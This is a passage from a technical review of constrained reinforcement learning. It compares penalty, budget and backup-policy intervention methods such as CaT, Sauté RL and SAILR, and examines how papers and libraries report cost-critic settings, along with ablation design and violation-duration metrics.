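$$\kappa \ge \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{strict}}}{\phi},$$

where $R_{\text{free}}$ is the best return without a constraint and $R_{\text{strict}}$ the best return if every episode must keep to the limit. To find $\phi$, take the average cost of a policy, counting episodes over the limit as zero, and subtract the highest such average that any policy can reach from $d$. If some policy can incur exactly 25 units in every episode, $\phi$ is zero and the theorem gives no finite threshold. With unit costs, setting the limit to 25.5 would avoid this without allowing any additional violations in a single episode.

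Satisfying the average constraint is easier than finding the best policy that satisfies it. In the paper's example, the first two routes each earn 8 and cost 5, the third earns 3 and costs 3, and the limit is 4. The agent must choose each route at least 10 per cent of the time. It switches to the third route once $\kappa$ exceeds 1, or once a Lagrangian weight exceeds 2.5, and then has a return of 4 and an average cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8, which doesn't match the listed costs). But an agent that took the first two routes half the time would have an average cost of exactly 4 and a return of 5.5. Neither a fixed $\kappa$ nor a fixed Lagrangian weight singles out that policy, although a learned multiplier that stayed around 2.5 could come close to it. If every episode had to stay within the limit and there were no 10 per cent minimum, the agent would always take the third route and earn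 3.

The formula is also difficult to implement. The program divides each penalty by $\gamma^t$ so that discounting doesn't shrink it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplies a penalty at step 500 by about 150 and one at step 1,000 by about 23,000. The augmented state doesn't include the time, so a critic would have to predict very different penalties for the same augmented state at different steps.

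The experiments used two algorithms, Safe DQN and Safe SAC. Safe DQN trains on the penalised reward. It multiplies $\kappa$ by 0.95 whenever recent episodes all stay within the limit, down to a fixed minimum, and never raises it. Safe SAC also trains two cost critics and selects only actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost stays within $d$. On two Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with a limit of 15, Safe SAC had the highest return among the methods that met the limit, over five runs. CPO had a similar return but exceeded the limit, while FOCOPS and another method met it with lower returns. These results appear only as learning curves. They also don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Safe SAC filters actions too.

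In a gridworld, both algorithms met the limit of 2 after about 1,000 episodes. Safe DQN has no action filter, so its result is better evidence that the penalty can work alone.

### Handing control to a backup policy

Budgets and penalties reach the agent only after it has incurred cost. In Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, a backup policy $\mu$ takes over before the violation. The method, SAILR, compares the risk of the agent's proposed action with the risk of letting the backup act now:

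$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

Here $\bar Q$ estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the backup controls all later steps. If the difference exceeds the threshold $\eta$, the backup acts instead.

Recovery RL uses the risk itself rather than this difference. Suppose the proposed action has a risk of 0.95 and the backup's action has a risk of 0.93. With a threshold of 0.1, Recovery RL would intervene, although the backup would barely reduce the risk. With $\eta = 0.08$, SAILR would let the agent act, because the difference is only 0.02. If the two risks were 0.30 and 0.05, both methods would intervene.

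When the backup takes over, the program stores the action the agent proposed, gives it a negative reward and treats the next state as terminal. The recorded episode ends there, so the backup's actions don't enter the learner's data. The learner can therefore be plain PPO, and after training it should be able to act without the backup.

This works only if every state where the backup might intervene has at least one action that would not trigger it. Otherwise, the agent may follow a path to an unavoidable takeover because the reward collected along the way outweighs the penalty. Without the backup, the same path leads to a violation.

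Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy is almost as safe as the backup, but their bound includes the term $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. In their experiments with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta$ reached 0.08 for a point robot and 0.2 for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, so the term reached 8 and 20. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound gives no guarantee at these settings. It is informative when $\eta$ is close to zero, as in some of the point-robot runs. The return can also suffer if the best safe policy would often trigger a takeover. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a 1 per cent (discounted) chance of a takeover, the bound on return allows a loss of 2 out of a possible 100.

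The experiments compared SAILR with CPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO and a method that filters actions with a learned cost critic. On the point robot, over ten seeds, SAILR had fewer violations during training and was safer and had higher returns after training. On half-cheetah, it had far fewer violations during training and ended with returns similar to CPO's. The baselines had no backup policy or model of the robot, so the comparison mainly measures how useful such prior knowledge is.

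One half-cheetah version intervened based on a one-step prediction. It had no violations during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe without the intervention. Versions that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the one-step rule intervened too late, in states where no action could have prevented the takeover.

### Recovery, cost critics and reported cost

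Suppose a robot is in a hazard that costs 1 unit per step. It can leave in three steps or in six, earns nothing until then, and has a value of 50 once outside. What it learns from this depends on the method:

- In CaT, with $\delta = 0.2$ at each step inside, leaving in three steps is worth 24.8 and leaving in six is worth 12.3. The agent learns to leave quickly.
- In Sauté RL, an agent with 10 units left keeps 7 or 4 of them, so it also has a reason to hurry. With 2 units left it overspends either way, and from then on every action earns $-n$. It learns nothing about how to leave.
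- With Jiang and colleagues' penalty, each further unit costs $\kappa$ even after the agent has overspent, so leaving early remains better.
- In SAILR, the learner's episode has usually ended before the robot enters the hazard. The backup may know how to leave, but the learner gets no practice.

CaT is a reasonable choice when small violations are common and the agent can recover from them. Intervention makes more sense when a violation would damage the robot and a reliable backup exists.

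CaT, Sauté RL and Safe DQN need no separate cost critic because their reward critic learns the consequences of violations, including violations many steps away. The correct predictions of any single critic of penalised reward change whenever the penalty does. This happens in CaT as $p_i$ rises during training, but Sauté RL avoids it by keeping $n$ fixed. SAILR does need an estimate of future cost under the backup policy, but it uses this to decide on takeovers, not to compute cost advantages. Errors in this estimate can be more serious than in PPO-Lagrangian, where the multiplier keeps rising if measured cost is too high. When Wagener and colleagues replaced their smoothed cost with a 0-or-1 signal on the point robot, only the version with an accurate model of the robot remained safe in training and achieved high returns.

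Episodic cost can be compared between CaT and PPO-Lagrangian, provided that episodes run to full length in both. Solo-12's episodes lasted 10 seconds at 50 steps per second, so CaT's torque violation rate of 0.5 per cent means about 2.5 steps per episode, while N-P3O's rate of 8 per cent means 40. The program should record the return before it multiplies the rewards by $1-\delta$. Otherwise, a policy with many violations appears to perform the task worse than it does.

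Sauté RL also continues after the budget runs out, so its measured cost includes everything that happens afterwards. With $d = 25$, an average cost of 25 means that PPO-Lagrangian has met its constraint, but for Sauté RL it means either that every episode used exactly its whole budget or that some exceeded it. The share of episodes over budget is therefore more informative than the mean. Comparing returns fairly would require lowering the Lagrangian agent's limit until both agents exceed the original budget equally often.

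When a backup can intervene, the cost recorded in training results from the actions of both the agent and the backup. Measuring the learned policy's own cost requires separate episodes with the backup switched off, as in Wagener and colleagues' tests. If the backup will stay on after training, the combined cost is the relevant measure, but it should be reported with the number of takeovers, because an agent that constantly relies on the backup can have the same cost as one that rarely needs it.

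## What papers and libraries report, and how to test these choices

Readers can correct a reported cost for takeovers, discounting or early stopping only if they know how the program handled each one. Eleven papers from 2017 to 2026 disclose more of these settings than one might expect, but with one consistent gap.

### Disclosure in eleven papers

Four of the eleven can be compared on all five choices. One is the CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues. The other three are *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PCPO; *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which compared eight algorithms built on TRPO; and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024), which proposed a new measure of safety during training. In the table, "not stated" means the description of the experimental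 settings doesn't mention the choice.

| Paper | Cost critic | γ_c | λ_c | Scaling of cost advantages | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | Appendix: network with the policy's layer sizes | Appendix: one γ, 0.995 | Appendix: 0.5 or 1, by task | Not stated | Appendix: lengths, and a fall in one task |
| Yang and colleagues | Appendix: network or linear model, by task | Appendix: one γ, 0.995 or 0.999 | Appendix: 0.5 or 1, by task | Not stated | Appendix: lengths, with task rules left to earlier papers |
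| Zhao and colleagues | Appendix: separate network | Appendix: one γ, 0.99 | Appendix: one λ, 0.95 or 0.97 | Not stated | Appendix: at most 1,000 steps |
| Eckel and colleagues | Text: layer sizes only | Text: defined, but only one discount factor listed, 0.99 | Text: one λ, 0.95 | Not stated | Text: only one task can end early |

All four papers list a discount factor and a GAE parameter, but none describes how cost advantages are scaled, so readers have to check the code. This is the most serious gap for anyone reproducing CPO, because its linearised constraint fails if the code standardises cost advantages without also rescaling the measured excess.

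The other seven papers each state at least one of the choices, usually because that choice is part of what they study. Satija and colleagues give the discount factor of their cost estimates, and Sootla and colleagues explain why theirs is 1. Kim and colleagues describe their multi-head cost critic, and Sun and colleagues describe their terminal reward. Both Lee and colleagues and Girgis and colleagues describe how they standardise.

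*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an exception because it mentions scaling but doesn't study it. The method shifts reward and cost advantages to a mean of zero. This shift can't affect the method's constraint, because the relative changes in action probability average to zero, so any constant added to the cost advantages cancels. Dividing by $\sigma_c$ would affect the constraint, because the algorithm compares the cost advantages with the remaining cost allowance, $(1-\gamma)(d - J_c)$.

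Eleven hand-picked papers can't show how common each omission is in the field, but they suggest that authors report settings with a familiar symbol, such as $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, more reliably than operations that appear only as a line of code.

### Disclosed settings that are easy to misread

The CPO paper publishes $\lambda_c$ for every task, along with batch sizes, cost limits and the settings of the network that predicts failures. But most of its main learning curves don't show the cost that the environment charges. They show

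$$C^+ = C + \alpha\,\Delta,$$

where $C$ is the raw cost, $\Delta$ is the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps and $\alpha$ is a weight. Achiam and colleagues say so openly and explain that CPO constrains this quantity. The one exception is the point robot that collects apples, whose episodes were too short for the extra term.

The difference between $C^+$ and $C$ can be large. The four-legged robot in the circle task ran for 500 steps per episode, with $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.995$ and a limit of 10. If it never left the safe area but the network predicted a 5 per cent risk at every step, its discounted shaped cost would be about 9.2 and its raw cost would be zero. A curve close to the limit therefore shows that CPO controls the quantity it constrains, but the raw cost may be anywhere from zero up to the curve.

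A separate figure in the same paper plots the raw cost with and without the extra term. The term generally improved compliance, and CPO nearly met its limits even without it. This figure, rather than the main curves, is the right one for comparing raw cost with a later paper.

Yang and colleagues reused four of these tasks with the same cost limits, $\gamma$ and $\lambda_c$, but left out the failure prediction, so the limits apply to the raw cost. They also list a trust region of $\delta = 10^{-4}$, where the CPO paper used 0.01. Step length grows with $\sqrt{\delta}$, so each update can move the policy only about a tenth as far. Their algorithm, PCPO, averaged 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than earlier methods and about 15 per cent more reward. The comparison is consistent because all the algorithms used the listed settings, but it doesn't show how PCPO would compare with CPO as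 first published.

Papers sometimes give two different values for the same setting. In GUARD's appendix, the text gives a GAE parameter of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.01 for every network, while the table of settings gives 0.97 for GAE and 0.001 for the value and cost networks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the two GAE values correspond to horizons of about 17 and 25 steps. A reader would need the code or the original logs to tell which values produced the results.

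The same table lists no cost network for TRPO-IPO, an algorithm that adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective. TRPO-IPO performed worst of the three Lagrangian-type methods in both reward and safety. The missing critic could explain this result, but the way the code handles the barrier could explain it just as well. Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit $d$ to zero for every method, and the barrier contains $\log(d - J_c)$, which is undefined at $d = 0$ whenever the agent incurs any cost, so the code must use some workaround.

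### Defaults in three libraries

When a paper names a library instead of listing its settings, a reader has to find the defaults. The table below shows what the documentation and code of three libraries specify.

| Library | Values or options | Details that affect cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO, documentation | γ = 0.99; λ = λ_c = 0.95; limit 25 and initial ν of 0.001 in the example | Lists no separate γ_c; divides the combined advantage by 1 + ν |
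| OmniSafe, documentation and code, library from 2023 | Options for γ, γ_c, λ, λ_c and advantage scaling, with values in a YAML file for each algorithm | The on-policy buffer ignores γ_c; the "standardising" option only centres cost |
| safety-starter-agents, 2019 | Separate value networks with `objective_penalized`; one network with `reward_penalized` | Safety Gym episodes run for 1,000 steps |

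Defaults can also differ between algorithms in the same library. SafePO uses a critic learning rate of 0.0003 for PPO-based algorithms and 0.001 for TRPO-based ones, so comparing PPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian at default settings changes the critic's training as well as the policy update. SafePO's network size also varies by robot, with 64 units per layer for most robots and 256 for Doggo and Ant.

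Early termination is easier to recognise in OmniSafe than scaling. The README lists `PPOEarlyTerminated` and `TRPOEarlyTerminated` as separate algorithms, so a reader can tell from the name that violations can end the episode, but no algorithm name indicates scaling.

OmniSafe stores every setting in its YAML files, so authors can publish the file they used without taking up space in the paper. This would help a lot, but it isn't enough when the code doesn't use an option such as `cost_gamma`. Authors should also name the release or commit, since the defaults and the code that reads them can change.

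### Why settings go missing

The four papers in the first table give no reasons for their omissions, so any explanation is partly inference. But they document three practices that make omissions more likely.

Achiam, Yang, Zhao, Xuan and their respective colleagues take the simplest approach and define discounted cost with the same $\gamma$ as discounted reward. This makes $\gamma_c$ equal to $\gamma$ by definition, so there is no second number to report. That probably explains most cases where papers don't report $\gamma_c$. It doesn't explain why Eckel and colleagues define $\gamma_c$ separately but list only one discount factor. They may have used the same value for both.

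Inherited code is another likely cause. SafePO describes its PPO and TRPO settings as basically the same as the "community version", and Zhao and colleagues built GUARD on Safety Gym, SafeRL-Kit and OpenAI's teaching code. Researchers who adopt a data buffer also adopt its treatment of cost advantages, perhaps without noticing, though that last part is a guess. Matching settings are weak evidence of a shared origin. For example, Eckel and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian has the same $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and initial multiplier as SafePO's, but its multiplier learning rate is 0.005 instead of 0.035.

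Researchers also tend not to tune shared settings separately for each algorithm. Zhao and colleagues used the same layers, learning rates and trust region for all their methods and tuned only settings specific to one method, such as the multiplier's learning rate. Achiam and colleagues ran every algorithm with the same parameters. This keeps a comparison consistent, but a shared value may suit one algorithm better than another. For example, the Lagrangian baseline used the same $\lambda_c$ that prevented unsafe steps in CPO, but might have done better with a different value.

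Page limits are an unlikely explanation for the missing details, because papers have room for them in appendices. Page limits are sometimes blamed, but no source here gives this explanation. GUARD's appendix includes 16 tables of the robots' sensors and actuators, while a sentence on how the program centres or divides cost advantages would take one line.

The price of experiments is a better explanation for missing ablations. It can't explain missing descriptions, because stating a setting requires no extra runs.

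### What an ablation would cost

Suppose a researcher wants to compare three cost critics, three values of $\gamma_c$, three ways of scaling cost advantages and two termination rules. Every combination together makes

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 54$$

settings, or 540 runs with ten random seeds each. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline needs only the baseline, two alternatives for each of the first three choices and one for termination, which makes 8 settings and 80 runs.

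Zhao and colleagues report training times that can be used to estimate roughly how long these tests would take. On a server with a 48-core processor and one graphics card, six million steps took about seven hours, and 30 million steps, which they used for high-dimensional robots, took about 60 hours. If runs don't overlap, the total times for one algorithm on one task are as follows.

| Design | Runs | At 7 hours per run | At 60 hours per run |
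|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations, ten seeds | 540 | 158 days | 3.7 years |
| One change at a time, ten seeds | 80 | 23 days | 200 days |
| All combinations, two seeds | 108 | 32 days | 270 days |

These are substantial amounts of computing, but benchmark projects already use more. GUARD's results cover 45 combinations of robot, task and obstacle, with eight algorithms and two seeds, or 720 runs. At the stated training times, these runs would have taken about 13,500 hours, more than three times as long as the full design on a simple robot. They cover many tasks, which is a reasonable goal for a benchmark, but they don't test the implementation choices.

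Changing one choice at a time misses interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose each step of a 1,000-step episode has an independent 2.5 per cent chance of a unit cost. Raising $\gamma_c$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the standard deviation of discounted cost from 1.1 to 3.2. With $\lambda_c = 1$, cost advantages near the start of the episode grow by about the same factor. This gives cost more weight in the policy update if the program only centres the advantages, but standardising them removes most of the increase. An experiment that varied $\gamma_c$ with centring alone could not separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of a larger effective multiplier.

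Running all 54 combinations with only two seeds each is a good compromise. Two runs give little information about any single combination, but the researcher can compare the options for one choice by averaging over the other choices. Each critic, each value of $\gamma_c$ and each scaling method then has 36 runs, compared with ten for an alternative in the one-at-a-time design. If the spread between runs is similar in both designs, the standard error of a comparison is about half as large. Every pairing of a $\gamma_c$ value with a scaling method has 12 runs, enough to reveal a large interaction. However, a few combinations that fail completely could dominate these averages.

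### A test a reader could run

A suitable starting point is PPO-Lagrangian on the Safety Gym task in which the Point robot has to reach goals, with 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. Training for six million environment steps in batches of 30,000 gives 200 updates. If the multiplier can rise by 0.035 per update, it could reach about 7 by the end of training. The researcher would keep $\lambda = \lambda_c = 0.95$, standardise reward advantages throughout and vary the following choices.

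| Choice | Baseline | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | Separate network | Cost head on the reward critic; two cost networks, using the larger prediction |
| γ_c | 0.99 | 0.95; 0.999 |
| Cost advantages | Centred | Unscaled; standardised |
| Termination | None | At the first violation, with $r_e = 0$ |

A single critic trained on penalised reward isn't in the table because it can't discount cost with a separate $\gamma_c$. It needs a separate comparison with the baseline, in which both discount factors are 0.99.

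OmniSafe's on-policy buffer needs a small change before it uses $\gamma_c$, and missing this could ruin the experiment. A good check is to confirm that identical stored costs produce different advantages under different values of $\gamma_c$.

If episodes stop at the first violation, the multiplier goes to zero under a limit of 25, so the 27 combinations with termination would be nearly identical. The program could prevent this by multiplying the batch's cost per step by 1,000 before comparing it with the limit. Without termination, the result equals the mean episodic cost, so the same rule works with or without termination.

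Numerical settings not listed in the table can also change the result. Yang and colleagues found that PCPO with one type of projection violated its constraint more than unconstrained TRPO on a traffic task. They traced this to the conjugate gradient method, an iterative routine that approximates the update direction. Raising the number of iterations from 10 to 20 reduced both the approximation error and the violations. PPO doesn't need this routine, but a repeat of the experiment with CPO should use a fixed number of iterations that is high enough for an accurate approximation.

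After training, the researcher should run every policy for perhaps 100 full-length episodes on new obstacle layouts, with termination switched off, and record the undiscounted episodic cost, the return and the share of episodes with a cost above 25. The cost rate comes from the training log. Both the cost rate and the return may differ between settings even if the multiplier brings every final cost to the limit.

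The independent unit is the training run. A thousand test episodes of one policy measure that policy precisely but reveal nothing about what another seed would have produced. If final costs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 and are roughly normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the mean has these widths:

| Seeds | Interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 90 |
| 3 | ± 25 |
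| 5 | ± 12 |
| 10 | ± 7 |

GUARD averages two seeds, and Eckel and colleagues average three. Their results also show why a researcher should plot individual runs. On one task with a cost limit of 5, the Lagrangian version of SAC had a mean final cost of 6.3, which described none of its runs, because some ignored the forbidden area and others ended with no cost.

The same paper includes Circle2D, an environment in which an agent moves towards the centre of a circular forbidden area and has to find the best permitted point. Training took one million steps, compared with ten million on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so Circle2D would suit a first test of critics or scaling. It is less suitable for testing $\gamma_c$, because episodes last at most 50 steps. If costs are evenly spread, discounting at $\gamma_c = 0.99$ leaves 79 per cent of their total over 50 steps, compared with 10 per cent over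 1,000.

### Measuring how long violations last

An agent that spends 25 consecutive steps in a hazard has the same episodic cost and cost rate as one that touches a hazard briefly 25 times. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure that separates them, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each batch $D$ of training episodes, the program finds the longest unbroken run of costly steps in every episode, divides it by the episode's length and keeps the largest result:

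$$\mathrm{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{L_\tau},$$

where $m_\tau$ is the longest run in episode $\tau$ and $L_\tau$ is the episode's length. In a 1,000-step episode, the agent that stays in the hazard scores 0.025 and the one with 25 separate contacts scores 0.001. EMCC is the average over batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training and average only the highest tenth of the batch values, to focus on the worst behaviour.

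On the hardest version of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. WCSAC's violations therefore lasted much longer, which the cost rate doesn't show. Yet WCSAC's final policy had a cost of 0.01 and CPO's had a cost of 8.28, against a limit of 5. EMCC adds information about exploration, but it can't replace a measurement of the final policy.

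An agent can have a low EMCC even when it has settled on breaking the constraint. The TRPO-Lagrangian agent walked straight through the forbidden area on three of the four levels. On one of these, its final cost was 9.00. Nine consecutive steps out of 50 give a ratio of 0.18, which is exactly its EMCC in the last two thirds of training. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which would reveal this case because the cost stays above the limit.

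The number of episodes per batch also affects EMCC. The on-policy algorithms collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and the off-policy ones collected one. If episodes are independent, taking the highest tenth of batches selects roughly the worst 1 per cent of episodes when each batch has ten, but the worst 10 per cent when each has one. EMCC therefore makes on-policy algorithms look worse than off-policy ones with the same behaviour. This is not a problem in the PPO-Lagrangian test as long as every setting collects the same number of episodes per batch.

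Termination is harder to handle. Eckel and colleagues argue that dividing by episode length makes EMCC a fair measure for episodes that end early. Early in training on a one-legged robot with a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episodic cost than SAC-LB, an off-policy algorithm with a logarithmic barrier, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. The correction goes too far when the first violation ends the episode. An agent whose episode ends with a violation at step 5 scores $1/5 = 0.2$, the same as one that spends 200 consecutive steps in a hazard during a 1,000-step episode.

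The safest use is therefore in full-length test episodes, where the longest run of costly steps would show whether an agent trained with termination gets stuck in a hazard. Reporting that run in steps next to the normalised value would make the result easier to interpret.

### Settings a paper should state

A paper on constrained reinforcement learning should include the following, in the text or an appendix:

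- the cost critic's design, including any layers, loss or optimiser it shares with the reward critic;
- $\gamma$, $\gamma_c$, $\lambda$ and $\lambda_c$, even where the values are equal;
- the cost limit, and whether the program compares it with discounted, undiscounted or predicted cost;
- any centring or division of reward and cost advantages, and any normalisation of the raw cost;
- the multiplier's initial value, learning rate and upper bound, or the corresponding penalty weights;
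- every event that ends an episode, the terminal reward, and the value the critics use for the state after it;
- whether the plotted cost is raw or shaped, and whether it comes from training or from separate test episodes;
- the number of seeds, the length of test episodes, and the library's version or commit with the configuration file.
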